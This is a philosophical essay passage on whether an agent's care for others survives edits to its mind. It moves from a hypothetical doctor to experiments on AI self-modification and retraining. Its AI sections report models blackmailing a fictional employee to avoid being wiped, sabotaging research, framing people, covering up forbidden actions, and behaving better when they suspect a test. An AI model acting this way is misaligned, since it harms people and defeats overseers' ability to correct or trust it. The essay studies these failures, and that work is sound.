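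Now suppose that each edit comes with a free scanner for the hospital. She approves all 50 of the edits that would leave her care intact, and 45 of those that would end it. Her care would survive only 50 of the 95 edits she approves, or about 53 per cent. She is as honest and well informed as before, but her approval now mostly reflects the hospital's need for a scanner.

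## What else could show that care has survived?

Asking the doctor before an edit mostly tells us what she expects it to achieve. Her colleagues could instead watch her afterwards for signs that she still cares about her patients. They could ask five questions about the later self, each with a short name:

- *Target*: does she respond to the patient's good, or to a stand-in for it, such as a rule, a score or the thought of being a good person?
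- *Robustness*: would she still help if her circumstances were different but the patient's need were the same?
- *Reversal*: if she learned that the edit was harming the people it should help, would she try to undo it?
- *New cases*: does she help when no habit or rule of hers covers the situation?
- *Cost*: does she give up something she wants in order to help?

### Target: the person or a stand-in

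Suppose two doctors each sit up all night with a dying man. One wants him to be comfortable, and the other only wants to do whatever is right. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that something is wrong with the second doctor.

Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the distinction behind this argument with the sentence "I want a sloop", which can mean that I want a particular sloop or that I want some sloop or other. Likewise, a person who wants to do what is right may want particular things that are in fact right, such as a friend's recovery (the *de re* reading), or may want to do whatever turns out to be right (the *de dicto* reading).

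Smith argues against externalism, the view that a moral judgement moves people only if they also have a suitable desire. He asks externalists to explain why good people's motives reliably change when their judgements do. Suppose you have always voted for the libertarians, and a friend convinces you that you ought to vote for the social democrats. If you are good and strong-willed, you will now want to. Externalists can't explain this by your old desire to vote libertarian, but they can explain it by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks they must then treat that desire as the source of all a good person's moral motives. On that account, good people would want their children to be happy only because it was right to want this. Smith says that good people care about such things directly, and that caring only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice". His example is a man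 who saves his wife rather than a stranger, but only because he believes it is right.

Lillehammer replies that good people sometimes need the desire to do right. In one case, a woman who is tired of her husband, and for the moment indifferent to his feelings, meets someone charming at a party. Only her desire to do right keeps her from having an affair. In another case, a father learns that his son is a murderer, and knows that the state will execute his son if he goes to the police. He goes because he thinks he should. It would be strange to require a good father to have a direct desire to send his son to his death.

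Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argued in 1999 that externalists don't have to accept Smith's picture of a good person. According to Wallace's commentary (2001), she thinks the desire to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for other people, and that someone who starts with only that desire may develop such concern in time. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, adds that we don't usually find a similar attitude fetishistic outside morality, such as wanting to do whatever is good for one's health.

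The desire to do right can also restrain direct care. Smith borrows a phrase from Bernard Williams, who thought that a man has "one thought too many" if he stops to consider whether morality permits him to save his drowning wife. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, answers that the wife might want him to consider it if reaching her meant driving his boat through twenty swimming children.

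These replies show that wanting to do right needn't be a vice, but they don't show that it is a form of care. If the husband in Smith's example saves his wife only because he wants to do right, he doesn't care about her, whether or not we call him a fetishist. But the doctor may want to be a good person, or to follow her triage rule, and still care about her patients. To tell whether she does, we need to know whether she is also motivated by their good.

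Arpaly's *Moral Worth* suggests a test. Diana and Deirdre both behave well, Diana because she wants to do right and Deirdre because she wants things like other people's wellbeing. A teacher then convinces them both that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, while Deirdre might say "screw morality, I am not going to do that". We could try something similar after edit B by telling the doctor that a faulty monitor has given a very sick man a low score. If she cares about him, she will worry about the man and not just the error in her records.

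A person can pay close attention to someone's state without caring about them. In *Manifestations of Virtue*, Ali (2020) imagines the emperor Caligula telling a joke to make someone laugh, which he wants only because laughing will cause them great pain. So Target has to concern what a person wants for its own sake, which is hard to observe.

People who care can also seem not to. The woman at the party may seem to have stopped caring about her husband, but Arpaly thinks Lillehammer is too quick to assume that someone who feels no sympathy can't be acting to spare another person's feelings.

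### Robustness: circumstances that never arise

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) argues that love, friendship and honesty depend partly on what people would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. An opportunist and an honest person may both tell you the truth today, but the opportunist would lie if it paid. Similarly, a friend must be disposed to help you in a range of situations, not only your present one.

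Pettit expects friends to help when you need it, unless they have a stronger reason to be elsewhere. What a friend would do after the friendship had ended doesn't count. So we should ask what the doctor would do with the dispositions she has after the edit.

What a person would do in unlikely circumstances matters as much as what they would do in likely ones. Suppose one man visits his sick wife nine days out of ten and misses the tenth because there are no buses. Another visits his sick wife every day but would stop if she lost her money, which almost certainly won't happen. The second wife gets more visits but has more reason to doubt that her husband loves her. Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, explains that on Pettit's view we want protection from other people's freedom to decide against us, not just good odds that they won't.

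A test of robustness identifies people whose kindness depends on mood or convenience. In an earlier paper, also called *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly discusses Flaubert's Madame Bovary. After an unhappy affair, Bovary sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps, but she loses interest in orphans as soon as she has a new lover.

Hurley objects that a robust disposition to help isn't enough for friendship. He imagines a stranger who, after a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*, helps you even more reliably than your friends do. You might be glad of the help, but you wouldn't think you had gained a friend. Whether the stranger cares about you depends on how the procedure works. If he feels sick whenever he fails to help you, he may only want to avoid the nausea. But if he now wants your good for its own sake, he does care about you, even if you aren't friends.

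Real concern can also fail the test. Ali describes two examples. Julia Markovits's fanatical dog-lover rescues a drowning stranger, but would have ignored the stranger if his own dog had been there. Thomas Hurka's cowardly soldier acts bravely just once, throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Markovits and Hurka think these acts deserve full moral credit. Fearnley disagrees with Markovits, and argues that whether someone acts for the right reasons depends partly on what they would have done in other circumstances.

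Whoever is right about moral credit, the dog-lover seems to have cared about the stranger, though much less than about his dog. So failing Robustness may show only that a person's care has a low weight. Arpaly's view fits this, because it bases moral credit on what a motive is directed at, not on how many situations the motive would survive.

### Reversal: undoing a harmful edit

The reversal test applies Railton's counterfactual condition to a single edit. We tell the person after the edit that it is doing harm, and see whether she tries to undo it, even if it can't be undone.

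This test is especially good at detecting what edit C does. Suppose that on each of a hundred evenings the doctor does two units of good for a regular instead of three for a stranger. By her old weights, the regulars have gained 200 units and the strangers have missed 300, so the edit has caused a net loss of 100. By her new weights, the strangers' 300 counts as 150, so she thinks the edit has produced a net gain of 50. If a colleague shows her records of another hundred evenings like these, the edit will look even better to her. Records of any other choices she makes correctly by her new weights will have the same effect, because she prefers a regular only when he gains more than half of what the stranger would have gained.

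Someone with a selfish reason to avoid doing harm can pass this test. Kant's prudent grocer charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable, and he would drop a pricing rule that cheated his customers if they might find out. A hospital manager who feared lawsuits would drop a harmful triage rule just as quickly. To rule out such motives, we would have to convince the person that nobody else would ever learn of the harm.

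A caring person may refuse to undo an edit because she doesn't believe the evidence against it, or because her moral opinions conflict with what she cares about. Huckleberry Finn thinks helping Jim escape is stealing. He decides to turn Jim in but can't bring himself to do it. Suppose a clinic had strengthened Huck's will so that he always followed his conscience, and Jim was back in slavery as a result. Huck might be miserable about it and still refuse to undo the edit because he believed he had done the right thing.

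### New cases: when no habit or rule applies

Arpaly describes Steve, a teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. Such a record is normally a sign of devotion to students, but Steve might just have a blind work ethic, which would have made him equally dependable as the manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory. We can't tell which from his attendance, because either would produce it. We would learn more if one of his students stopped coming to school and Steve went to find out why.

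Suppose that after edit B, a woman tells the doctor treating her that her small son is alone at home, then loses consciousness. The triage rule doesn't apply to the boy, because he isn't a patient. If the doctor sends someone to the house, she is doing more than following the rule.

A new case can also reveal a stand-in for concern that a familiar case hid. In another of Arpaly's examples, Ron would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is a fellow Jew. He believes it is wrong to kill Jews but not generally wrong to kill people. Someone who saw only how he treated Tamara might think he valued human life, but would learn otherwise if he came to hate someone who wasn't Jewish.

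Intelligence can be enough to pass this test. A clever person who wants admiration will handle unfamiliar emergencies very well if somebody is around to admire her. Caring people may fail the test because they don't see what the new situation requires. Arpaly mentions a parent who runs her adult son's life and asks him, "But if no one tells you what to do, how will you know?" She may love him very much, and treating him this way may have been right when he was six.

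### Cost: giving something up

Arpaly thinks the more a person cares about something, the more it takes to stop them from acting for its sake. One person keeps helping others even while severely depressed. A fair-weather philanthropist helps until she has serious troubles of her own. A third gives to charity one Sunday morning because someone phones and her credit card is near the bed. All three may want to do other people good, but they differ in how much they care.

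Whether a sacrifice shows care depends partly on how much the person minds making it. Ali discusses Bradford Cokelet's example of a cult member who dislikes having money in her wallet and gives it to anyone who asks. Giving away twenty dollars is no sacrifice for her. People may also accept a real loss or risk to get something they want more. Ali imagines a man who steps in front of a drunk driver's car to stop it, hoping to collect insurance money for an injury. He takes a serious risk and may save lives, but he doesn't care about anyone else on the road.

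Edit A makes it easier for the doctor to stay with a patient in pain, because his pain no longer distresses her. It also makes it easier for her to leave, as in Batson's escape experiments. So her colleagues should look at whether she gives up things she still wants, such as sleep. Edit C halves the most she will give up to help a stranger, so she will sometimes stay in bed when she would previously have got up to help.

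People who have nothing to spare can fail this test even if they care a great deal. Arpaly points out that it takes much less indifference to refuse help when you are grieving than when you are happy, so the same refusal can reflect different degrees of indifference. Other caring people never face the test, because all the help they give happens to be easy.

### The edits compared

The table assumes that the doctor cared about her patients before the edits, and that each edit does only what the clinic says. Edit A removes her discomfort at their pain but leaves her sorrow. The row for edit C describes how she treats strangers. The last two rows describe an agent that helps only out of habit and one that helps only for praise.

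| | Target | Robustness | Reversal | New cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Passes | Passes, unless she relied on distress | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless she relied on distress |
| Edit B | Passes, as the score is a means | Passes, except when the score misleads her | Passes | Passes outside triage | Passes |
| Edit C | Passes | Passes less often | Fails | Passes less often | Pays half as much |
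| Edit D | Passes if she minds about people she can't help | Fails when a promise prevents her | Passes if she promises more carefully | Passes unless a promise prevents her | Passes |
| Habit only | Fails | Passes in familiar settings | Fails | Fails | May pass |
| Praise only | Fails | Fails when unobserved | Passes if others would find out | Passes if observed | Passes if the praise is worth more |

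Counting how many tests a person passes would be misleading, because someone who helps only for praise can appear to pass four of the five while people are watching. Target comes closest to what caring is, at least on Arpaly and Schroeder's account. The other tests mainly help us find out whether a person really passes Target, and how much they care. We need them in Edit C, where the doctor passes Target because she still wants strangers to do well for their own sake, but the Reversal and Cost tests show that she has lost part of her concern.

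Helm would want a sixth test, for feeling, because the neighbour's helper who feels nothing could pass the other five. The doctor could pass them too if edit A also removed her sorrow.

### When a test changes the answer

The main difference between a person who helps for praise and one who cares is what they would do if nobody could find out. Watching them removes the condition under which that difference would show.

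The doctor's colleagues could test her secretly, but she might suspect it. Suppose she helps only for praise, which is worth 10 units to her, and the burden of helping is 3 units. She will help if she thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that someone will find out. If the burden is 8 units, she needs to think the chance is more than 80 per cent. A more burdensome test is therefore more likely to expose her, even if she is fairly suspicious, but more people who care moderately and are tired will also fail it. The same problem arises with AI models that suspect they are being tested.

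Some people never need to hide anything because they haven't faced the situation in which they would behave badly. Arpaly imagines a friend who has never done you wrong, and who cheerfully informs on you when the Nazis come to power. You couldn't have learned that he would do this from years of friendship in easier times, and he may not have known it either. Hurley notes that people may also have a selfish reason to develop such dispositions, if they can do so without detection. They would get the benefits of seeming trustworthy and could still betray someone when it benefited them.

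Testing can also change the person. A nurse who practises unusual emergencies for an exam becomes familiar with them and can then handle them by habit. If colleagues ask the doctor whether she would give up a harmful triage rule, she may start checking its results for the first time in months. A man who visits a lonely neighbour only to impress an observer may grow fond of her and keep visiting after the observer has gone.

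The doctor's colleagues do have one advantage, because they know what the clinic changed. If they knew her well before edit B, and the edit replaced only her method of sorting patients, they have little reason to suspect that it also made her secretly willing to abandon them. If they didn't know what an edit had changed, they would have to rely much more on tests that she might pass without caring.

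## What do changed and self-changing AI systems show?

AI developers can run the old and new versions of a system side by side. The doctor's colleagues can't do that, even though they know what the clinic changed. Developers also choose what to reward a system for and retrain it if it behaves badly, and some researchers have let AI models rewrite their own instructions. Experiments on these systems show what a change does to behaviour more directly than any study of doctors does, but it is much less clear that the systems cared about anyone to begin with.

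### Sympathy without spite

Anyone building a caring mind from scratch would have to decide which human motives to include. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers this choice for a hypothetical brain-like AI. The AI's reward function, code that scores what happens as good or bad, would shape what it comes to want. Our innate drives shape our wants in a similar way. For example, we enjoy eating when hungry, and we come to want many things because of it.

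Byrnes describes four social drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" does the same when the friend's feelings are about you, so you want your friends to think well of you, and over time you come to take pride in being a certain kind of person. "Schadenfreude Reward" makes it pleasant to think that an enemy is suffering, and "Provocation Reward" makes you want to pick fights.

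Byrnes thinks an innate setting, which treats another person as a friend or an enemy, determines whether people feel the kind drives or the hostile ones. A programmer could fix the setting at "friend", and the AI would then never enjoy anyone's suffering. Byrnes isn't worried that this would make it too soft to stop a bully, because an AI that sympathises with the victims and can plan has all the motive it needs. The doctor could likewise restrain a violent visitor to protect a nurse without wanting him to suffer. On Helm's account, she should be angry with him if she cares about the nurse, but she can be angry without wanting him hurt. So leaving out spite needn't remove any care.

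Byrnes thinks we sympathise with people partly by briefly simulating what they feel, so an AI without some major human emotion might simulate people badly. For example, a doctor who had never felt spite might not understand why a patient refuses to let his brother visit. Byrnes suggests that an AI might need a very low level of spite, or might need it only during training, unless programmers find a way round the problem.

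### Too much sympathy and too little

An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, even if they wanted something else. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He includes Approval Reward to prevent this, because in humans it leads to respect for other people's preferences and for social norms. Extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm that restraint, and extremely weak sympathy would have no effect. He infers that some range in between should work, but doesn't know where it is.

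A simple calculation shows how the range could disappear. Suppose an AI nurse multiplies any change in a patient's pleasure by s, the strength of its sympathy. Fetching his lunch raises his pleasure by 2 and lowers the nurse's own reward by 1, so it fetches lunch only if s is above 0.5. Putting him on a drip against his will would raise his pleasure by 4, but overriding his wishes lowers the nurse's Approval Reward by 20, so it leaves him alone if s is below 5. If s is between 0.5 and 5, the nurse is helpful and respects his wishes.

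If the nurse invents a drug that would raise the patient's pleasure by 400, it will give him the drug against his will unless s is below 0.05, and at that strength it won't fetch his lunch. No value of s then works unless the nurse also becomes much more averse to overriding his wishes. The argument that some range of s works therefore assumes that the options stay roughly the same, but a very capable AI would keep discovering new ones.

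The nurse with the drug has plenty of sympathy, but unless a good life consists only of pleasure, the nurse now responds to only part of the patient's good.

Approval Reward can go wrong too. An AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, and one that was honest only because it feared being caught would lie once it was clever enough to get away with it. Byrnes replies that people also act from pride when nobody can reward them for it. For instance, someone may try to live up to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. He concludes that an AI's virtues could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if its designers got the setup right.

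Much depends on how the AI comes to take pride in a virtue. Byrnes imagines a man who might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires love wine or because he loves it himself. If an AI starts by wanting a supervisor's approval, Byrnes expects it to learn to *seem* honest before it learns to be honest, because the supervisor reacts to how it comes across. He would rather start with something the AI likes or dislikes in its own right. An AI that hated being confused, for example, might come to take pride in explaining things truthfully. He thinks compassion can develop in a similar way, when we learn that it is good to have compassionate people around and then take pride in being compassionate ourselves.

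The AI also has to sympathise with the right things. Byrnes worries that it might be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Even humans, he says, constantly decide whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and partly choose whichever feels better. Shutting someone out is the same escape that Batson offered the women who watched Elaine. It would be easier still for an AI that could edit what triggered its sympathy, since it could stop minding about a suffering person by no longer classing them as a person.

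Programmers could try to correct such mistakes by giving the AI fresh examples of what is kind or honest. But Byrnes thinks that if they never stop, new technology will eventually produce situations in which the examples no longer match what the programmers meant. If they do stop, he thinks the AI's old reactions will lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. This resembles his value drift dilemma, and he has no solution to either. He thinks an AI built along these lines would want to keep its social drives once it could rewrite itself, but says he hasn't examined this carefully.

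### Models that write their own instructions

Language models can already change themselves in a limited way. Before each conversation, a model usually receives a *system prompt*, a text with instructions on how to behave. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI and Gemini-3 Pro from Google.

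Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared itself finished. If it adopted the draft, the process began again. Some models had instructions to create a better version of themselves, some to make themselves happier, and some had no assigned goal. Stroganov ran every combination three times, for a total of 54 runs. Most had a limit of 20 rounds, but one GPT-4o run went on to 101.

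This process did not retrain the models, so it was closer to letting the doctor rewrite a notice she reads at the start of every shift than to an operation at the clinic.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared as a value in most of the nine runs for every model, usually from the first version of the prompt. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite themselves, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers. The models seem to have mostly written down values they already had from training. None of them wrote prompts about deceiving or dominating people when they had no assigned goal.

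This is mildly reassuring, but none of the three shared values is concern for others. A person can be honest, clear and curious and have no interest in how other people's lives go. Helpfulness is closer to care, and it appeared in most runs of every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four of nine. The wording was also less stable than the list of shared values suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty.

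In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It removed its instructions about how to apply its values, reasoning that values produce behaviour by themselves, and found no loss of ability in its own tests. But the model still had every habit that its training had given it, and those habits alone may explain the result. The run therefore may not be a case of a mind keeping its concern after discarding the means of carrying it out.

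The instruction to become happier had the largest effect on how the models wrote about other people. On average, they mentioned the user in 99 per cent of the prompts they wrote to improve themselves, but in only 31 per cent of those they wrote to be happier. For the Claude models, Grok-4 and GPT-4o, the second figure was below 10 per cent. This may reflect the instructions rather than a loss of concern, since Stroganov had told them that the goal was to make the model happier and not the user. A nurse who filled in a form about her own wellbeing might not mention her patients either. The study didn't measure how the models treated users while following these prompts, which would tell us more.

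### Earlier versions judge their successors

Stroganov did compare behaviour once, in the runs where models tried to improve themselves. For a sample of the changes, the model answered one of its own test questions again, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, following the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counted only if the same answer won both times.

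This comes close to asking the earlier self for its approval, with the advantage that the earlier version can see what its successor does and doesn't have to predict it. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available, so the table covers five models. The last column leaves out each run's first change, which started from an empty prompt.

| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No stable preference | Later changes only (new / old / neither) |
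|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

Claude Opus 4.5's seven wins are limited evidence that it changed itself wisely, because five came from first changes, which replaced an empty prompt with one it had written. With an empty prompt, a model behaves as its developer trained it to, so these five wins show only that Claude preferred its answers under its own prompt to its answers under no prompt. Across all five models, the first prompt won 9 of 16 such comparisons and lost 5. Only four comparisons test Claude Opus 4.5's later changes, far too few to show that it can keep rewriting itself safely.

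GPT-5.1 adopted every one of its changes as an improvement, but its earlier versions preferred the old answers more than twice as often as the new ones. In one of its runs, the prompt grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge repeatedly chose the shorter and more concrete answer. So even if nobody has manipulated it, a model can approve a change in good faith and get results that are worse by its own earlier standard. The models were also careless about evidence, relying on a single conversation for each test. In 631 notes about their tests and decisions, they never considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

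GPT-4o's choice changed with the order of the answers every time. Stroganov concludes that GPT-4o's rewriting made no difference to its answers, and the rewrites fit that conclusion. In one round, GPT-4o changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and called this a "remarkable evolution". But a judge that always favoured the answer it read first would give the same result, so GPT-4o may just be bad at telling answers apart.

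In all these comparisons, the judge decided which answer better served the request, and a model that helped only for praise could do very well at that. The judge was also always the model under study. Stroganov discloses Claude's help in writing up the research as another possible source of bias.

### Values that become tips

A written value's function can also change as an agent revises it. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave AI agents short statements of values and had them improve a computer program over fifteen sessions. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5. The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's four broad types of human value: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence, which includes concern for other people's welfare.

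In the main experiments, the researchers restored the original statement before each session. In another version, the agents could edit their values and carry the edits forward. The task was a contest problem about drawing a polygon under certain constraints. With fixed values, agents with the openness statement averaged 571,927 points and those with the conservation statement averaged 511,544. When the agents could revise their values, the openness average fell to 557,242 and the conservation average rose to 536,851. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank to about a third of its former size. The self-transcendence agents also scored lower, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

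Liang and colleagues found on a preliminary reading that most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and that they tended to grow to several times their original length. This may be sensible if all that matters is a good polygon, but the statements had begun as guidance for any situation. If the doctor's concern for people in need turned into a long list of tips for her own ward, she might do excellent work there but not know what to do about a patient's small son who was home alone. The researchers didn't test the revised values on other tasks.

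They also rewrote the openness statement without letting the agents change it. One version turned the same priorities into strict rules, and another turned them into outcomes to weigh against each other. Average scores fell to 559,659 with the rules and 561,063 with the outcomes. This is a little like edit B, which changes how the doctor decides but not her aims. The new versions were longer than the original, so the change of form may not explain the drop. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will act the same way just because a rewritten instruction is meant to express the same values.

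These are all scores for code that made nobody better or worse off. The study can show that written values affect an agent's work and that an agent may reshape them to suit a task, but not whether an agent that revises a statement about other people's welfare then treats anybody differently.

### Retraining that carries over

Retraining changes the model itself, not just the text it reads. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a serious fault in its Claude models. In one test, which used a fictional scenario, the AI reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Other tests gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

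The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar situations in which an AI resisted the temptation. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also thought through its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With roughly three times as much of this training text, it fell to about 1 per cent.

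Their best method did as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, which was also much less like the tests. The text consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Talking about ethics wasn't enough by itself, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the rewriting.

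Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of the retrained models. Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce overall misbehaviour in this assessment, while the model trained to give advice did best. Similarly, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, it almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

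Stories also helped. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behaved admirably, its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In separate experiments, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later training that rewarded models for harmless behaviour.

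These results make it plausible that a change to a model's character can spread well beyond the examples that produced it, but developers can't count on this. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, also at Anthropic, studies what happens inside models and has been investigating cases in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

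### Does the model care about Kyle?

A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle may do so for his sake or because blackmail is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues print the reasoning of one model that refused after the advice training. It mentioned the damage the emails could do to Kyle's marriage, which they might destroy, and not wanting to violate anyone's privacy. But most of its reasons concerned its own integrity and the company's right to decide, and it called blackmail "a fundamental betrayal of basic ethical principles". Arpaly's Diana, who wants to do right, would give much the same reasons. We don't know whether the model would still refuse for the sake of Kyle's marriage if it were convinced that ethics permitted blackmail in this case.

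The model's written reasons may not have caused its refusal, either. The researchers had trained it on well-reasoned ethical advice, so we would expect it to write similar reasoning whatever the cause.

There is also some doubt about whether the concern belongs to the model or to the Claude character it plays. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, although only the name had changed and the same people might have suffered. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what do you think?" and "what does Claude think?", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model isn't fully attached to the Claude character. If so, the training may have produced a model that can play a kind character but can also stop playing it.

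Nobody has settled whether these systems care about others for their own sake. On Helm's account, a model would need a whole pattern of emotions focused on the person. GPT-5.1 wrote in its prompts that it was allowed to feel glad, but Stroganov had asked it to make itself happier and had no way to check whether it felt anything. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the model would need an intrinsic desire for someone's good. They identify human desires with the workings of the brain's reward system, so Byrnes's imagined AI might qualify more easily than a language model would. Frankfurt would ask whether the model wants to go on wanting that person's good. A model's statement that it does is weak evidence, because it learned from text in which people often say such things.

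So these experiments can tell us whether caring behaviour survives a change, but they can't yet tell us whether care does.

They also provide little evidence about whether the earlier self approved of the retraining, because Anthropic made that decision. Claude drafted and rewrote many of the training examples, but following instructions isn't the same as agreeing to the change. Anthropic's approval shows that it expected good results by its own values. That may be an excellent reason to retrain a system that blackmails people, but it isn't evidence about what the model valued before or whether the model would have wanted to keep those values.

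### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which it believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of a language model. One turns the long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state into a description in ordinary language, and the other estimates the original numbers from that description. The researchers train the pair together until the estimates are close to the originals, which should happen only if the description contains much of the same information. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so they checked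 their main findings with other methods.

A test can be badly misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model mistreats people in 20 per cent of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 95 per cent of tests, its measured rate of mistreatment will be about 2 per cent. If it is suspicious in only 10 per cent of real situations, its actual rate in use will be about 18 per cent.

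As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues mostly retrained models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't have read about it. The models could still have noticed that the story was rather contrived, since the assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds the means to prevent this in the same inbox.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes looking inside the model directly more important.

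### Tests that researchers can run now

Researchers can already run versions of most of the tests proposed for the doctor. The easiest is to try new cases by training a model on one kind of material and then seeing how it treats people in quite different situations, as Anthropic did with the advice training. To learn more about care, researchers should include cases that no ethical rule in the training material covers.

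Robustness is almost as easy to test. Researchers can keep a person's need the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the AI's name, the prestige of the person asking, or whether anyone is likely to read the transcript. A model that helps only under one name fails the test.

Researchers could also use Stroganov's setup to test whether a model would undo a harmful change to its own prompt. After the model had rewritten its prompt, they could show it records in which the new prompt had led it to give frightened users worse help, then let it keep the prompt or change it back. A comparison group would see equally critical records about something trivial, such as punctuation. Restoring the old prompt only when people had suffered would look more like concern, since a model that was just responding to criticism would restore it in both groups. A blind judge from outside the study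 could also assess which version left people better off.

It is harder to find out what a model ultimately aims at. Researchers could convince it that a rule it follows no longer serves the people the rule was meant to protect, and see whether it still follows the rule. They could also read its internal states while it decides, to see whether they concern the person in trouble or an evaluator who may be watching. If a description of those states mentioned the evaluator and never the person, that would be strong evidence against care. Mention of the person's pain would be less decisive, because a system can represent someone's suffering accurately without minding it.

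Cost is the hardest of the five to test. The blackmail scenario is a rough test of it, since the AI can leave Kyle alone only by accepting being wiped and giving up its assigned goal. That would be an enormous sacrifice for a person, but it might not be one for a model. Until we know what, if anything, a model minds losing, we can't tell how much it has given up for anyone.
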